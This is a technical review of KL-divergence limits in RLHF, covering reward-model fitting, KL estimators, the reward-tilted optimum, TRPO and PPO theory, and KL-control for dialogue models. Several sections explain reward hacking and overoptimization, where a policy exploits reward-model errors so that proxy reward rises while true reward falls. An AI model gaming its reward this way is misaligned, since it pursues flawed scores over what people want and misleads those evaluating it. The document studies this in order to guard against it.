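# KL limits on policy updates when learning from preferences: trust regions, exploration and rewards outside their training data

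## Learned rewards, KL divergence and the two kinds of limit

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers use those comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to score any response. The language model then generates responses to new prompts, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Most versions of RLHF also limit how far the language model may move during this training, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. KL limits serve two purposes that the literature often conflates. One is to keep each update small enough that the data behind it stays relevant. The other is to keep the language model, throughout training, close to a starting model whose responses the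 reward model can score reliably.

In this setting a language model is a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses given a prompt. It writes a response one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and the probability of the full response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the standard training sequence. A pretrained model first learns to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model then writes pairs of responses, annotators compare them, and the reward model trains on the results. Finally, a copy of the fine-tuned model, called the target policy, begins reinforcement learning against the reward model. The reward model therefore trains on responses from the fine-tuned model but has to score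 responses from the target policy, which changes with every update.

### From comparisons to scores

Annotators compare because comparing is easier than grading. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the example of a rater who cannot tell whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can confidently pick the better of two. To turn such choices into numbers, RLHF borrows a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of an annotator preferring one response depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

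P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Equal rewards give a 50% chance either way. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 5 gives better than 99%. Training adjusts the network so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of this loss over the dataset, with y⁺ the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one:

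loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The loss for a pair is 0.69 when the network scores both responses equally, 0.31 when it scores the preferred response one point higher, and 1.31 when it scores it one point lower. Zhao describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. The network is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal state at the last token into a single number. Lambert (2026) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers most often train it for only one pass over the data, to avoid overfitting.

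The loss depends only on the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding the same constant to all of those scores changes no predicted preference, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary and a score of 4 means nothing by itself. The network also can't learn from a comparison of two mediocre answers whether either is any good.

It matters more for KL limits that the loss depends only on responses in the dataset. A response unlike any of those is out-of-distribution, and its score is an extrapolation from the fitted parameters. More comparisons from the same source give only limited help. Ackermann and colleagues show that if the network cannot represent human judgement exactly, the best fit on the fine-tuned model's responses generally differs from the best fit on a later policy's responses, even with unlimited data. The best fit trades off errors on different kinds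 of response according to how often each kind occurs, and the later policy changes those frequencies. They illustrate this with a toy task in which the policy picks a point in a square and the reward model has a single hidden layer of four units. The reward model ranked points accurately where the initial policy placed them. As the policy moved, the reward model's accuracy dropped, and the true reward first rose and then fell. A network flexible enough to represent every judgement would not need to trade off errors in this way, but a finite dataset would still contain almost no examples of responses that the fine-tuned model rarely writes.

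Accuracy on held-out comparisons, the standard check on a reward model, does not reveal this problem because the held-out pairs come from the same distribution as the training pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) says the reward model must be reliable in the parts of the output space toward which optimization pushes the policy. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of high-scoring responses, whether they are good or merely overrated. A random change of distribution might do little harm, since some errors would overrate responses and others would underrate them. The reward model's score is called the proxy reward, and what people actually want is the true reward. Overoptimization is the stage at which further gains in proxy reward lower the true reward, and reward hacking is the exploitation of reward errors that causes it.

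### KL divergence and its estimation

For two distributions p and q over the same responses, the KL divergence is the average log-ratio of their probabilities over samples from p:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. It is infinite if any outcome has positive probability under p but zero probability under q.

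KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. Let π be the target policy and π₀ the reference policy, the fixed or occasionally refreshed model that training tries to stay near, usually the supervised fine-tuned one. KL(π‖π₀), which Amos (2026), in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, and most of the field call the reverse KL, is an average over the target policy's responses. It grows when the policy often produces responses that the reference would almost never produce. The forward KL, KL(π₀‖π), is an average over the reference's responses, and it grows when the policy stops producing responses that the reference produced often. Supervised fine-tuning minimises a forward KL to its training data, so it tends to spread probability over all of that data. The reverse KL is the natural choice for protecting a reward model, because the danger is that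 the policy will produce unusual responses.

Nobody can carry out the sum over all possible responses, so practitioners estimate it. They sample a response from the target policy, compute its log-probability under the target policy and under the reference, and subtract. Because log-probabilities add up over tokens, so does the difference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual arrangement: the reward model's score arrives once, at the end of the response, and each token carries its own share of the penalty,

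β [log π(token | text so far) − log π₀(token | text so far)],

where β sets the price of each nat.

The sampled difference is correct on average but noisy. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* points out that it can be negative on a given batch, although the true divergence never is. A popular remedy, K3, replaces −log u with u − 1 − log u, where u = π₀(token)/π(token). The added term u − 1 averages to zero over the policy's own samples, so the estimate stays correct on average, and no single-sample estimate can be negative.

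A correct estimate of the divergence can still give the wrong gradient. Changing the policy's parameters changes both the log-ratio of each response and how often each response is sampled, and both affect the divergence. When the estimate is part of the loss function, automatic differentiation accounts only for the change in the log-ratio. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) show in *A Comedy of Estimators* that for the plain log-ratio this gradient averages to exactly zero, so the penalty does not restrain the policy on average at any β. Subtracting the plain log-ratio from the reward instead gives the right gradient. They trained two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and found that the log-ratio in the loss could make training unstable, while K3 in the reward made it collapse. K3 in the loss, as in the widely used algorithm GRPO (group relative policy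 optimization), trained stably despite a biased gradient, but the log-ratio in the reward gave better models. Two runs that report the same β may therefore restrain the policy by quite different amounts.

### Two limits, two sources of error

Reinforcement learning proceeds in batches. The current policy writes a set of responses, called rollouts, the reward model scores them, and the optimiser adjusts the parameters, often several times on the same batch. After the first adjustment, the policy being trained (the target policy) differs from the one that generated the rollouts (the behaviour policy), so the estimates of which responses beat the average describe a slightly different model. Weighting each rollout by the ratio of its new probability to its old one partly corrects for this, but the correction becomes unreliable when the ratios grow large. A step trust region therefore limits how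 far one update may move the target policy from the behaviour policy. Trust-region policy optimization, the 2015 method that gave such limits their standard form, is based on a theorem that bounds how much a limited step can worsen the policy. Its successor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), instead clips the probability ratios, which, as *OR Else* (2026) notes, does not by itself impose the formal KL constraint.

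This error comes from stale data. It would arise even with a perfect reward function, and it disappears whenever the policy generates a new batch. The step trust region is then re-centered on the current policy.

A reference penalty penalizes the target policy's total KL divergence from the reference policy, with weight β. The reference policy stays fixed during training. The penalty addresses the error that comes from using a reward model outside the range of its training data. Fresh rollouts don't fix this error, because once the policy has moved far from that data, even its newest responses get unreliable scores. The relevant behaviour policy here is the one that generated the responses annotators compared, and the reference policy stands in for it. This substitution is sound only if those responses came from the reference policy or one close to it. The penalty also helps preserve what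 the model learned before, and some developers keep it mainly for that reason.

He, Qu and colleagues (2026) write both limits in one formula in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*. They describe PPO-based training as maximising reward minus β KL(π‖π₀), subject to KL(π_old‖π) < ε, where π₀ is the initial model and π_old is the policy that generated the current rollouts. The KL directions differ because the step constraint averages over data already collected. They argue that as the current policy moves away from the initial model, the overlap between the two permitted regions shrinks and excludes good policies. This treats the reference penalty a little too strictly, since a large enough reward can outweigh it, but the two limits can certainly conflict late in training.

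Papers sometimes use the same term for both kinds of limit. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses "reference policy" for either the previous iterate or the initial fine-tuned model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the reference penalty as the Lagrangian form of a trust region. This is mathematically correct, since each β corresponds to some cap on total KL, but it is a different trust region from the one in the 2015 method. A reader can reliably tell the two limits apart by checking which policy the distance is measured from and whether that policy changes with every batch.

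Sometimes only one of the two limits is active. Lambert observes that many language-model runs take a single gradient step per batch. The target and rollout policies are then identical when the gradient is computed, so every ratio equals 1, clipping has no effect, and any limit on the policy comes from the reference penalty. Other recipes take more steps. Tülu 3, an open training recipe, used four passes over each batch for its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, and one for its 405-billion-parameter model to keep training stable.

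### The policy that the penalty favours

The reference penalty has an exact optimum, and it explains most of what the penalty can and cannot do. For a single prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)].

Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation and lets both terms share one logarithm:

−J(π)/β = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the quantities π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1. Call their sum Z and divide by it, which gives a proper distribution:

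π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The expression then becomes KL(π‖π\*) − log Z. Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two arguments are equal, so the best policy is π\*. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, calls this policy the reward-tilted reference. It is each response's reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then renormalised. A large β keeps π\* close to the reference, while a small β concentrates probability on the highest-scoring responses. The arbitrary zero of the reward scale does not affect π\*, because a constant added to every reward cancels in the normalisation.

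A response with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability at every β, however good it is. The result therefore depends on coverage, the probability that the reference gives to the responses a good policy would produce. Actual language models don't exclude any response completely because, as Ackermann and colleagues point out, a network with a softmax output, the usual final layer, never assigns exactly zero probability. But a rare response needs a higher reward to become as probable as a common one. If it is a thousand times rarer under the reference, its reward must be higher by β log 1000, or about 6.9β.

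Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A is bland, B is better, and C is a rare, odd response that the reward model badly overrates. Their reference probabilities are 0.70, 0.299 and 0.001, their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 5, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and −3. At β = 1, the tilt exp(reward/β) multiplies these probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 148.4, giving 0.70, 0.813 and 0.148. Dividing by their sum, 1.661, raises C's probability from 0.1% under the reference to about 9%.

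| Policy | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 70% | 29.9% | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| β = 1 | 42% | 49% | 9% | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| β = 0.5 | 3% | 9% | 88% | 4.51 | −2.56 | 5.8 |

Some optimization against the flawed proxy improves true reward. At β = 2 the policy moves probability from A to B, where the proxy is right, and C is still too rare to matter much. True reward peaks at β of about 1.7, and below that the losses from C outgrow the gains from B. The change is abrupt because the tilt is exponential. C overtakes B once β drops below 0.70, and by 0.5 it has nearly all the probability. Proxy reward improves steadily throughout, so someone watching only that column would miss the decline in true reward. Experiments on actual reward models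 have since found the same rise and fall.

The table also makes the penalty look better at separating good changes from bad ones than it is. A policy that always answered B would sit 1.2 nats from the reference and earn a true reward of 1. The tilted policy at β = 0.8 is also 1.2 nats away, but it gives C a 23% chance and earns −0.23. KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved, not whether it moved towards B or C. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes the same point more generally, that the penalty limits the damage a bad proxy can do but doesn't improve the proxy. KL divergence is also an average, so it can be small even when the probability of a rare response changes a lot. At β = 2 the divergence is only 0.04 nats, yet C has become ten times as likely, which illustrates Amos's remark that a small KL does not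 bound every probability ratio.

Estimating the KL from samples adds another source of error. At β = 1, a draw of A contributes −0.51 to the estimate, a draw of B 0.49, and a draw of C 4.49. C supplies most of the total KL, but a batch of ten samples will contain no C about 39% of the time, and the estimate will then understate how far the policy has moved.

A step trust region alone would not have prevented any of this, because small steps help optimise the objective reliably, and the objective here is wrong. Lowering β gradually from a very large value to 0.5 moves the policy from the reference to the last row of the table, which can take about twenty updates of roughly 0.01 nats each. Each update is small when measured on its own batch, but together they leave the policy 5.8 nats from the reference, with C at 88%.

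The example is easy to reason about because it has only three responses and their true rewards are known. In a real run nobody knows the true rewards, the overrated responses may be very numerous even if each is far rarer than one in a thousand, and training stops short of the exact optimum. The nine cases that follow, from trust-region policy optimization in 2015 to the agent training of 2026, each address something the example assumes: how large a safe step is, where true reward starts to fall, how wrong a proxy can be on rare responses, how a policy finds a good response that its reference seldom writes, or whether anything can tell C from B before training reaches it. The selection favours theorems with explicit conditions, experiments that check the proxy against a better judge, and recipes that developers have applied to large models. Some of the most recent recipes have no reference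 penalty. Many of these use verifiable rewards, which are computed by a rule or test, such as a check on a final answer. Lambert reports that their designers now worry more about drift from the policy that generated the rollouts than about drift from the starting model.

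## Trust-region policy optimization: bounding each update

A policy update relies on data that the old policy gathered, but the new policy will face different situations. For example, a language model that has learned to open its answers differently must continue from openings the old model seldom wrote, and the old rollouts contain little evidence about how well it will do that. Trust-region policy optimization (TRPO) aims to keep each update small enough that losses in such situations can't outweigh the gains estimated from the old data. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, developed it for simulated robots and video games, where a program computes the reward exactly, for instance from a robot's forward speed.

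The theory is stated for reinforcement learning in general, where a state is the situation in which the policy must choose an action. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Rewards can arrive at any step, and a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t. With γ = 0.99, these weights add up to 100, so the effective planning horizon is about 100 steps. A policy's performance, η(π), is its expected discounted total reward.

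### Predicting performance from old data

The advantage A(s, a) is the expected total reward after taking action a in state s, minus the expected total reward when the old policy chooses the action in that state. In both cases, the old policy makes all later choices. A positive advantage means that the action is better than the old policy's average choice.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the old policy's advantages give the new policy's performance exactly, provided one knows which states the new policy will visit:

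η(π_new) = η(π_old) + Σₛ ρ_new(s) Σₐ π_new(a|s) A(s, a)

Here ρ_new(s) is the expected number of visits that the new policy makes to state s, with later visits discounted. Since ρ_new is unknown before the new policy is run, the surrogate objective, L(π_new), replaces it with the old policy's visits, ρ_old(s), so that old rollouts are enough to estimate the objective. The old policy chose the actions in those rollouts, so the estimate weights each advantage by the importance ratio, π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s). On average, this weighting exactly corrects the action frequencies but leaves the state frequencies unchanged.

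For example, suppose a model writes two-word replies and almost always uses the same two words. It varies them just enough to show that replacing only one word earns a reward of 1. Replacing both earns −10, but the old policy almost never does that. If the new policy replaces each word independently with probability q, the surrogate predicts a gain of 2q. The true gain is 2q(1 − q) − 10q², or 2q − 12q². At q = 5%, the predicted gain is 0.10 and the true gain is 0.07. At q = 20%, the predicted gain is 0.40, but performance falls by 0.08.

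The surrogate has the same value and gradient as the true performance at the old policy, so a small enough step that improves the surrogate also improves the true performance. The gradient doesn't show how small the step must be.

### Kakade and Langford's bound

Kakade and Langford answered that for one particular kind of update. They mixed the old policy with a candidate π′ that usually picks better actions, so that at each step the new policy follows π′ with probability α and the old policy otherwise. In the slightly weakened form that the TRPO paper uses, their bound is

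η(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − 2εγα² / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that π′ has in any state. The surrogate gain is proportional to α and the penalty to α². Some small α therefore guarantees an improvement whenever π′ has a positive average advantage over the states that the old policy visits. It doesn't have to be better in every state.

The steps guaranteed to improve the policy are tiny. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and a candidate whose average advantage is 0.1 (normalised to reward per step), Kakade and Langford's formula recommends α = 0.00025, so the new policy would follow the better candidate once in 4,000 choices. Mixtures are also awkward for neural networks, because the resulting policy blends every candidate accepted so far and is no longer a single network.

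### The TRPO theorem

Schulman and colleagues extended the bound to any pair of policies by replacing the mixing probability with the total variation distance between the policies' action probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If one action falls from 60% to 50% and another rises from 40% to 50%, the total variation distance is 0.1. Let α now be the largest total variation distance in any state, and ε the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state.

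In one of its two proofs, "Trust Region Policy Optimization" runs the old and new policies side by side, using the same random numbers so that they choose the same action as often as possible. In every state, they agree with probability at least 1 − α. As long as they have agreed at every step, they are in the same state and the surrogate has no error. The probability that they have disagreed before step t is at most αt.

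Once the old and new policies have disagreed, the surrogate evaluates the new policy in the wrong state. The old policy's own choices have an average advantage of zero, and the new policy departs from those choices at most a fraction α of the time, so its average advantage in any state lies between −2αε and 2αε. Using the wrong state therefore changes the estimated advantage at a step by at most 4αε. The chance of an earlier disagreement is at most αt at step t, so the expected error at that step is at most 4α²εt. The discounted sum of these errors over all steps is at most 4εγα² / (1 − γ)². The bound contains α² because an error requires two departures from the old policy, as in the two-word example, where all of the error came from replies with both words replaced.

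Pinsker's inequality turns this into a statement about KL divergence. It bounds the square of the total variation by half the KL divergence. The TRPO paper uses a looser version without the half, and arrives at

η(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − C · maxₛ KL(π_old(·|s) ‖ π_new(·|s)), where C = 4εγ / (1 − γ)²

The KL divergence here compares the two policies' action probabilities in a single state, and the maximum is taken over all states, including those no rollout reached. C grows with ε because a single bad action can then reduce the return by more. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects the number of steps over which errors accumulate, and the other reflects the growing chance that the policies have already chosen different actions. The guarantee holds with the two policies in either order in the KL term. Total variation is symmetric, so Pinsker's inequality applies both ways, as *Group Adaptive Clipping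 Policy Optimization* (2026) notes.

An algorithm that maximises the right-hand side at every update can never make the policy worse. If the policy is unchanged, the right-hand side equals the old policy's performance, so its maximum is at least that high. The new policy's true performance is at least as high as this maximum.

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, C is 4 × 0.99 / 0.0001 = 39,600. If the surrogate predicts a gain of 0.1, the theorem guarantees an improvement only when the KL divergence in every state is below 0.1 / 39,600, or about 2.5 millionths of a nat. The tighter bound from Pinsker's inequality would raise this limit to only about 5 millionths.

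### A fixed limit on the average

Steps of that size would make training impractically slow, and Schulman and colleagues found it difficult to choose a smaller penalty coefficient that worked reliably. They therefore replaced the penalty with a hard limit, δ, on the average KL divergence over the states in the rollouts, since no one can check every possible state. The practical algorithm maximises L subject to this limit, and they used δ = 0.01 in all their robot experiments.

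The theorem gives no useful guarantee at that setting. Even if 0.01 were the maximum divergence over states, the penalty would be 396 for γ = 0.99 and ε = 1. The gain in the surrogate could be at most 100, because the discounted visits add up to 100 and no advantage exceeds 1. Limiting the average divergence instead of the maximum weakens the guarantee further. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that a state with a divergence of 1 nat hardly affects the average if it is rare enough. They also calculate that for a 4,096-token response the classical bound can allow an error of 1,677 when the maximum reward is 1.

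*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) later proved a bound that uses the average KL directly, which gives the practical algorithm a more principled basis. One update can lower performance by at most √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)², where ε is now the new policy's largest average advantage in any state. At δ = 0.01 and the same values of γ and ε, the bound is 1,400, while the largest possible loss is 100. The theory explains why limiting KL divergence is sensible and how the danger grows with the size of the step and the length of the task, but the value of δ comes from experiment.

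To compute each update, TRPO approximates the surrogate with a linear function and the KL divergence with a quadratic, finds the best direction, and starts with the longest step that the approximation permits. It then shortens the step until the surrogate itself improves and the actual KL is within the limit. Schulman and colleagues report that without this check the algorithm occasionally took steps that ruined the policy.

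TRPO learned to make three simulated robots swim, hop and walk, using networks of between 364 and 8,206 parameters. The natural policy gradient, a closely related method that uses a fixed penalty coefficient instead of a fixed KL limit, never learned to hop or walk forward. Limiting the maximum KL and limiting the average KL gave similar results on a simple pole-balancing task, the only one where the maximum could be enforced. The Atari results were more mixed. TRPO trained on individual trajectories beat deep Q-learning, then the best-known method, on four of seven games, but a method that combined tree search with supervised learning beat it on all seven. Each TRPO score came from one training run.

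### PPO's adaptive penalty and clipping

TRPO is complicated to implement because of its quadratic approximation, and it doesn't work with some common network designs. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) proposed two versions of proximal policy optimization (PPO), designed to be similarly reliable while using ordinary gradient steps, with several passes over each batch of rollouts.

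One version subtracts λ KL(π_old ‖ π_new) from the surrogate objective. After each update, the algorithm doubles λ if the average KL is more than 1.5 times a chosen target, and halves λ if it is less than the target divided by 1.5. Unlike the reference penalty, this penalty returns to zero with every new batch, because π_old is reset to the current policy.

The more popular version has no KL term. It uses the importance ratio r of each sampled action and maximises the average of

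min( r A, clip(r, 1 − c, 1 + c) A )

where the clip function moves any ratio outside the range to its nearest end, and c is usually about 0.2. Suppose an action with a positive advantage had a probability of 10%. Raising it to 12% increases the objective, but raising it further adds nothing, so that sample's gradient becomes zero. For an action with a negative advantage, the gradient becomes zero once the probability has dropped below 8%. The minimum matters when an action has moved the wrong way. If a bad action has become more likely, its gradient remains and pushes the probability back down.

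Schulman and colleagues compared these limits on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs per task. On each task, a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1.

| Limit on the update | Settings tried | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | −0.39 |
| Clipping | c = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target = 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty | λ = 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |

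The largest difference by far is between having some limit and having none, although the unlimited version's negative score is due to one task on which it did very badly. The differences among the limits are small given only 21 runs per setting, and a well-chosen fixed penalty scored close to the adaptive one. Across 49 Atari games, PPO learned quickly and had the highest average reward over the whole of training on 30. By the end of training, ACER, a more complicated method, led on 28 games and PPO on 19.

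PPO soon displaced TRPO. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) still describes PPO as the standard algorithm for fine-tuning language models and counts GRPO as a variant.

### Why clipping does not bound the KL divergence

Clipping removes the incentive to move the policy further but doesn't prevent it from moving. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) points out that the first gradient step on each batch is the same as it would be without clipping. The length of that step depends on the learning rate and the steepness of the objective. If the step carries a sample's ratio well past 1.2, that sample's gradient is zero and doesn't bring the ratio back.

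Other samples can then push the ratio further, because all actions share the network's parameters. Wang, He and colleagues proved in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) that this happens whenever the overall gradient points in a direction that also moves the clipped ratio outward. They found that condition in 25% to 45% of samples, depending on the task. On almost all their tasks, some ratios exceeded 4, although the nominal limit was 1.2.

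The sampled ratio can stay in range even when an update greatly changes the probabilities of actions that weren't sampled. Suppose three actions have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and only the first is sampled. An update could leave its probability at 50%, cut the second to one in a million and give the rest to the third. The sampled ratio would be exactly 1, but the KL divergence from the old policy would be 3.6 nats. If the second probability fell to zero, the divergence would be infinite, and Wang and colleagues use this case to prove that the divergence has no bound.

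The large vocabularies of language models worsen the mismatch between probability ratios and divergence. In an example from Qi and colleagues, a token's probability falls from 99% to 80%. Its ratio is 0.81, just inside the usual clipping range, although 19 percentage points of probability have moved to other tokens. A rare token that rises from 0.01% to 1% has a ratio of 100 and triggers clipping, even though it has gained less than one percentage point. Qi and colleagues therefore replace the ratio test with a direct estimate of the divergence.

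Clipping still has some theoretical support. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) observes that TRPO's guarantee rests on total variation, which bounded ratios do control. If every action's ratio in a state stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, the total variation in that state would be at most 0.1. But PPO checks only sampled actions and can't keep even those in range. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (Tan, Toledo and colleagues, 2024) notes that a separate theory, mirror learning, provides an improvement guarantee for the clipped objective.

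In practice, well-tuned PPO often stays close to the old policy. Engstrom and colleagues measured the KL divergence between successive policies on a simulated humanoid. The largest ratios repeatedly exceeded the clipping limit, but the average KL stayed below the 0.07 limit they set for TRPO. They attribute much of this behaviour to details of the code, and found that these details, including reward scaling and a falling learning rate, explained most of PPO's advantage over TRPO. A KL limit that depends on the learning rate is useful when someone monitors it, but the clipping width alone doesn't show how far a policy has moved.

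### Correct rewards and accumulated steps

Steady improvement does not guarantee a good final policy. Kakade and Langford describe a chain of 50 states with a reward at the far end, where two of the three actions lead backwards. A policy that chooses at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the reward, and until it does, its data provide no useful direction for improvement. They also showed that when an algorithm can find no better policy, its remaining distance from the optimum depends on how much more often an optimal policy visits some states than those states appear in the training data. This is an early version of the coverage problem, which smaller steps do not solve.

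For RLHF, the theorem's central assumption is that the reward is correct. The proof also assumes that the advantages are known exactly. η is the expected total of whatever reward the algorithm receives. When a reward model supplies the score, η is the expected proxy reward, so an update that satisfies the theorem may still lower the true reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls overoptimization unavoidable in RLHF because a learned reward is only an approximation, whereas the reward functions in traditional reinforcement learning are meant to describe the task completely.

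Small steps can also add up, as they did in the three-response example. Over short distances, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the policy, so n steps of δ nats in the same direction lead to a divergence of about n²δ from the starting policy, not nδ. This is exact for a policy that draws its actions from a normal distribution with a fixed spread. The TRPO robots trained for 200 updates at δ = 0.01. If every update had used the full δ and moved the mean in the same direction, the final policy would have been 400 nats from the first in each state. Real updates change direction, so the total is smaller, but the step limit does not cap it. For a robot with a correct reward, this distance is harmless and probably necessary, since the starting policy could not walk. The distance matters when the reward is learned, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found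 that in that setting the KL divergence from the initial policy rose throughout reinforcement learning.

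## The first language models held near a reference: logged dialogue and GPT-2

To limit this accumulated drift, two groups trained language models with a penalty for moving away from a fixed starting model. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, trained chatbots on logged conversations, and the chatbots couldn't try out new replies until training was over. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained OpenAI's GPT-2 on human comparisons and credited Jaques's work for their KL penalty. Both groups relied on a learned score that becomes unreliable away from its data. The score was a reward model for GPT-2 and an estimate of future reward for the chatbots.

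### Why a fixed batch leads to overestimates

The chatbots learned from 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a bot's reply. More than 40 dialogue models, with various architectures and training sets, wrote the replies in chats with people on a website, so the behaviour policy was a mixture. Most of the reward came from how people responded: the sentiment of their messages, the number of words they typed, how long they stayed, and how often they typed "ha". A bot also earned reward for staying close to the user's meaning and for asking questions. Learning from a fixed dataset like this, without collecting more, is called offline or batch reinforcement learning.

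Jaques and colleagues used Q-learning, which estimates the expected discounted reward, Q(s, a), that follows from taking action a in state s. Here an action is one of the 20,000 tokens in the vocabulary. For each token in the log, training moves the estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over all possible next tokens a′. The log supplies r and s′. But it contains almost none of the 20,000 tokens that could have followed, so the network has to extrapolate their values.

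Taking the maximum turns random errors into a consistent overestimate. Suppose ten possible next tokens appear often in the data. Each has a true value of 1, and the network's estimates of them have a standard deviation of 0.1. Another hundred tokens never appear. Each has a true value of 0, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. These errors average zero, but the highest of the 110 estimates nearly always belongs to one of the missing tokens, and it averages about 2.5. Q-learning then uses this inflated estimate in the training target for the previous token, so the overestimate passes back through the sequence. If every maximum adds an overestimate of 1, the total error grows to γ/(1 − γ). That is only 1 at the unusually low γ of 0.5 that Jaques and colleagues chose, but it would be 99 at γ = 0.99.

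Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error and traced it to three causes. The data may contain nothing similar to the action. It may contain too few examples to show what usually follows the action. Training also weights errors by how common each situation is in the data rather than under the current policy, the same mismatch that Ackermann and colleagues later found in reward models.

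An agent that gathers its own data usually recovers from such errors. If it overrates an action, it tries the action, gets less reward than predicted and lowers its estimate. The overestimate may even help by encouraging exploration. An offline agent never tries the action, so it gets no new evidence to correct the estimate, and its policy keeps shifting towards actions it overrates.

Fujimoto and colleagues showed this on a simulated hopping robot. They trained two agents at the same time, with the same algorithm and the same million steps of experience, but only one chose the actions. The other performed far worse in every trial. In another test, they gave an offline agent a million steps of expert data. It soon switched from the expert's actions to unfamiliar ones that it overrated, and its value estimates diverged.

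Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy was batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which restricts the agent to actions like those in the data. A generative model of the data proposes several candidate actions, a second network adjusts them slightly, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimated value. With a single unadjusted candidate, BCQ imitates the data, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning as the number of candidates and the size of the allowed adjustments grow. For a simplified version in a finite, deterministic environment, they proved that the learned policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any state in the data. In their robot experiments, BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the behaviour policy on every task.

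### KL-control and a pessimistic estimate

Jaques and colleagues also wanted to keep the policy near familiar actions, but they used a KL penalty. They already had a pretrained language model, and they argued that it gave a better picture of realistic speech than anything they could learn from 14,000 exchanges. With this model, p, as the reference policy, their KL-control objective is to maximise

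E[r(τ)] / c − KL(π ‖ p),

where τ is the full sequence of tokens. Multiplying by c gives the reference penalty in its usual form, with c in the role of β. They set c to 2. At each token, the objective adds up

r/c + log p(a|s) − log π(a|s).

The log p term keeps the language realistic by rewarding tokens that are likely under the reference. The −log π term is an entropy bonus that rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many tokens. If the reference gives a token 10% and the policy gives it 40%, log p contributes −2.30 and −log π contributes 0.92, for a net penalty of 1.39 nats. With no other reward, the log p term alone would make the policy always choose the reference's most likely token, while the entropy bonus alone would make it choose uniformly from all 20,000. Together they are largest when the policy equals the reference.

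One version of the algorithm adds these terms to ordinary Q-learning. Another, called Ψ-learning, also replaces the maximum with a softer operation:

Ψ(s, a) = r/c + log p(a|s) + γ log Σ exp Ψ(s′, a′)

Each Ψ(s′, a′) contains log p(a′|s′), so the sum weights every next token by its reference probability. A token with a reference probability of one in a million would need an overestimate of nearly 14, after division by c, to count as much as a token the reference was certain to choose. In the earlier example, an overestimate of 2.5 was enough to determine the maximum.

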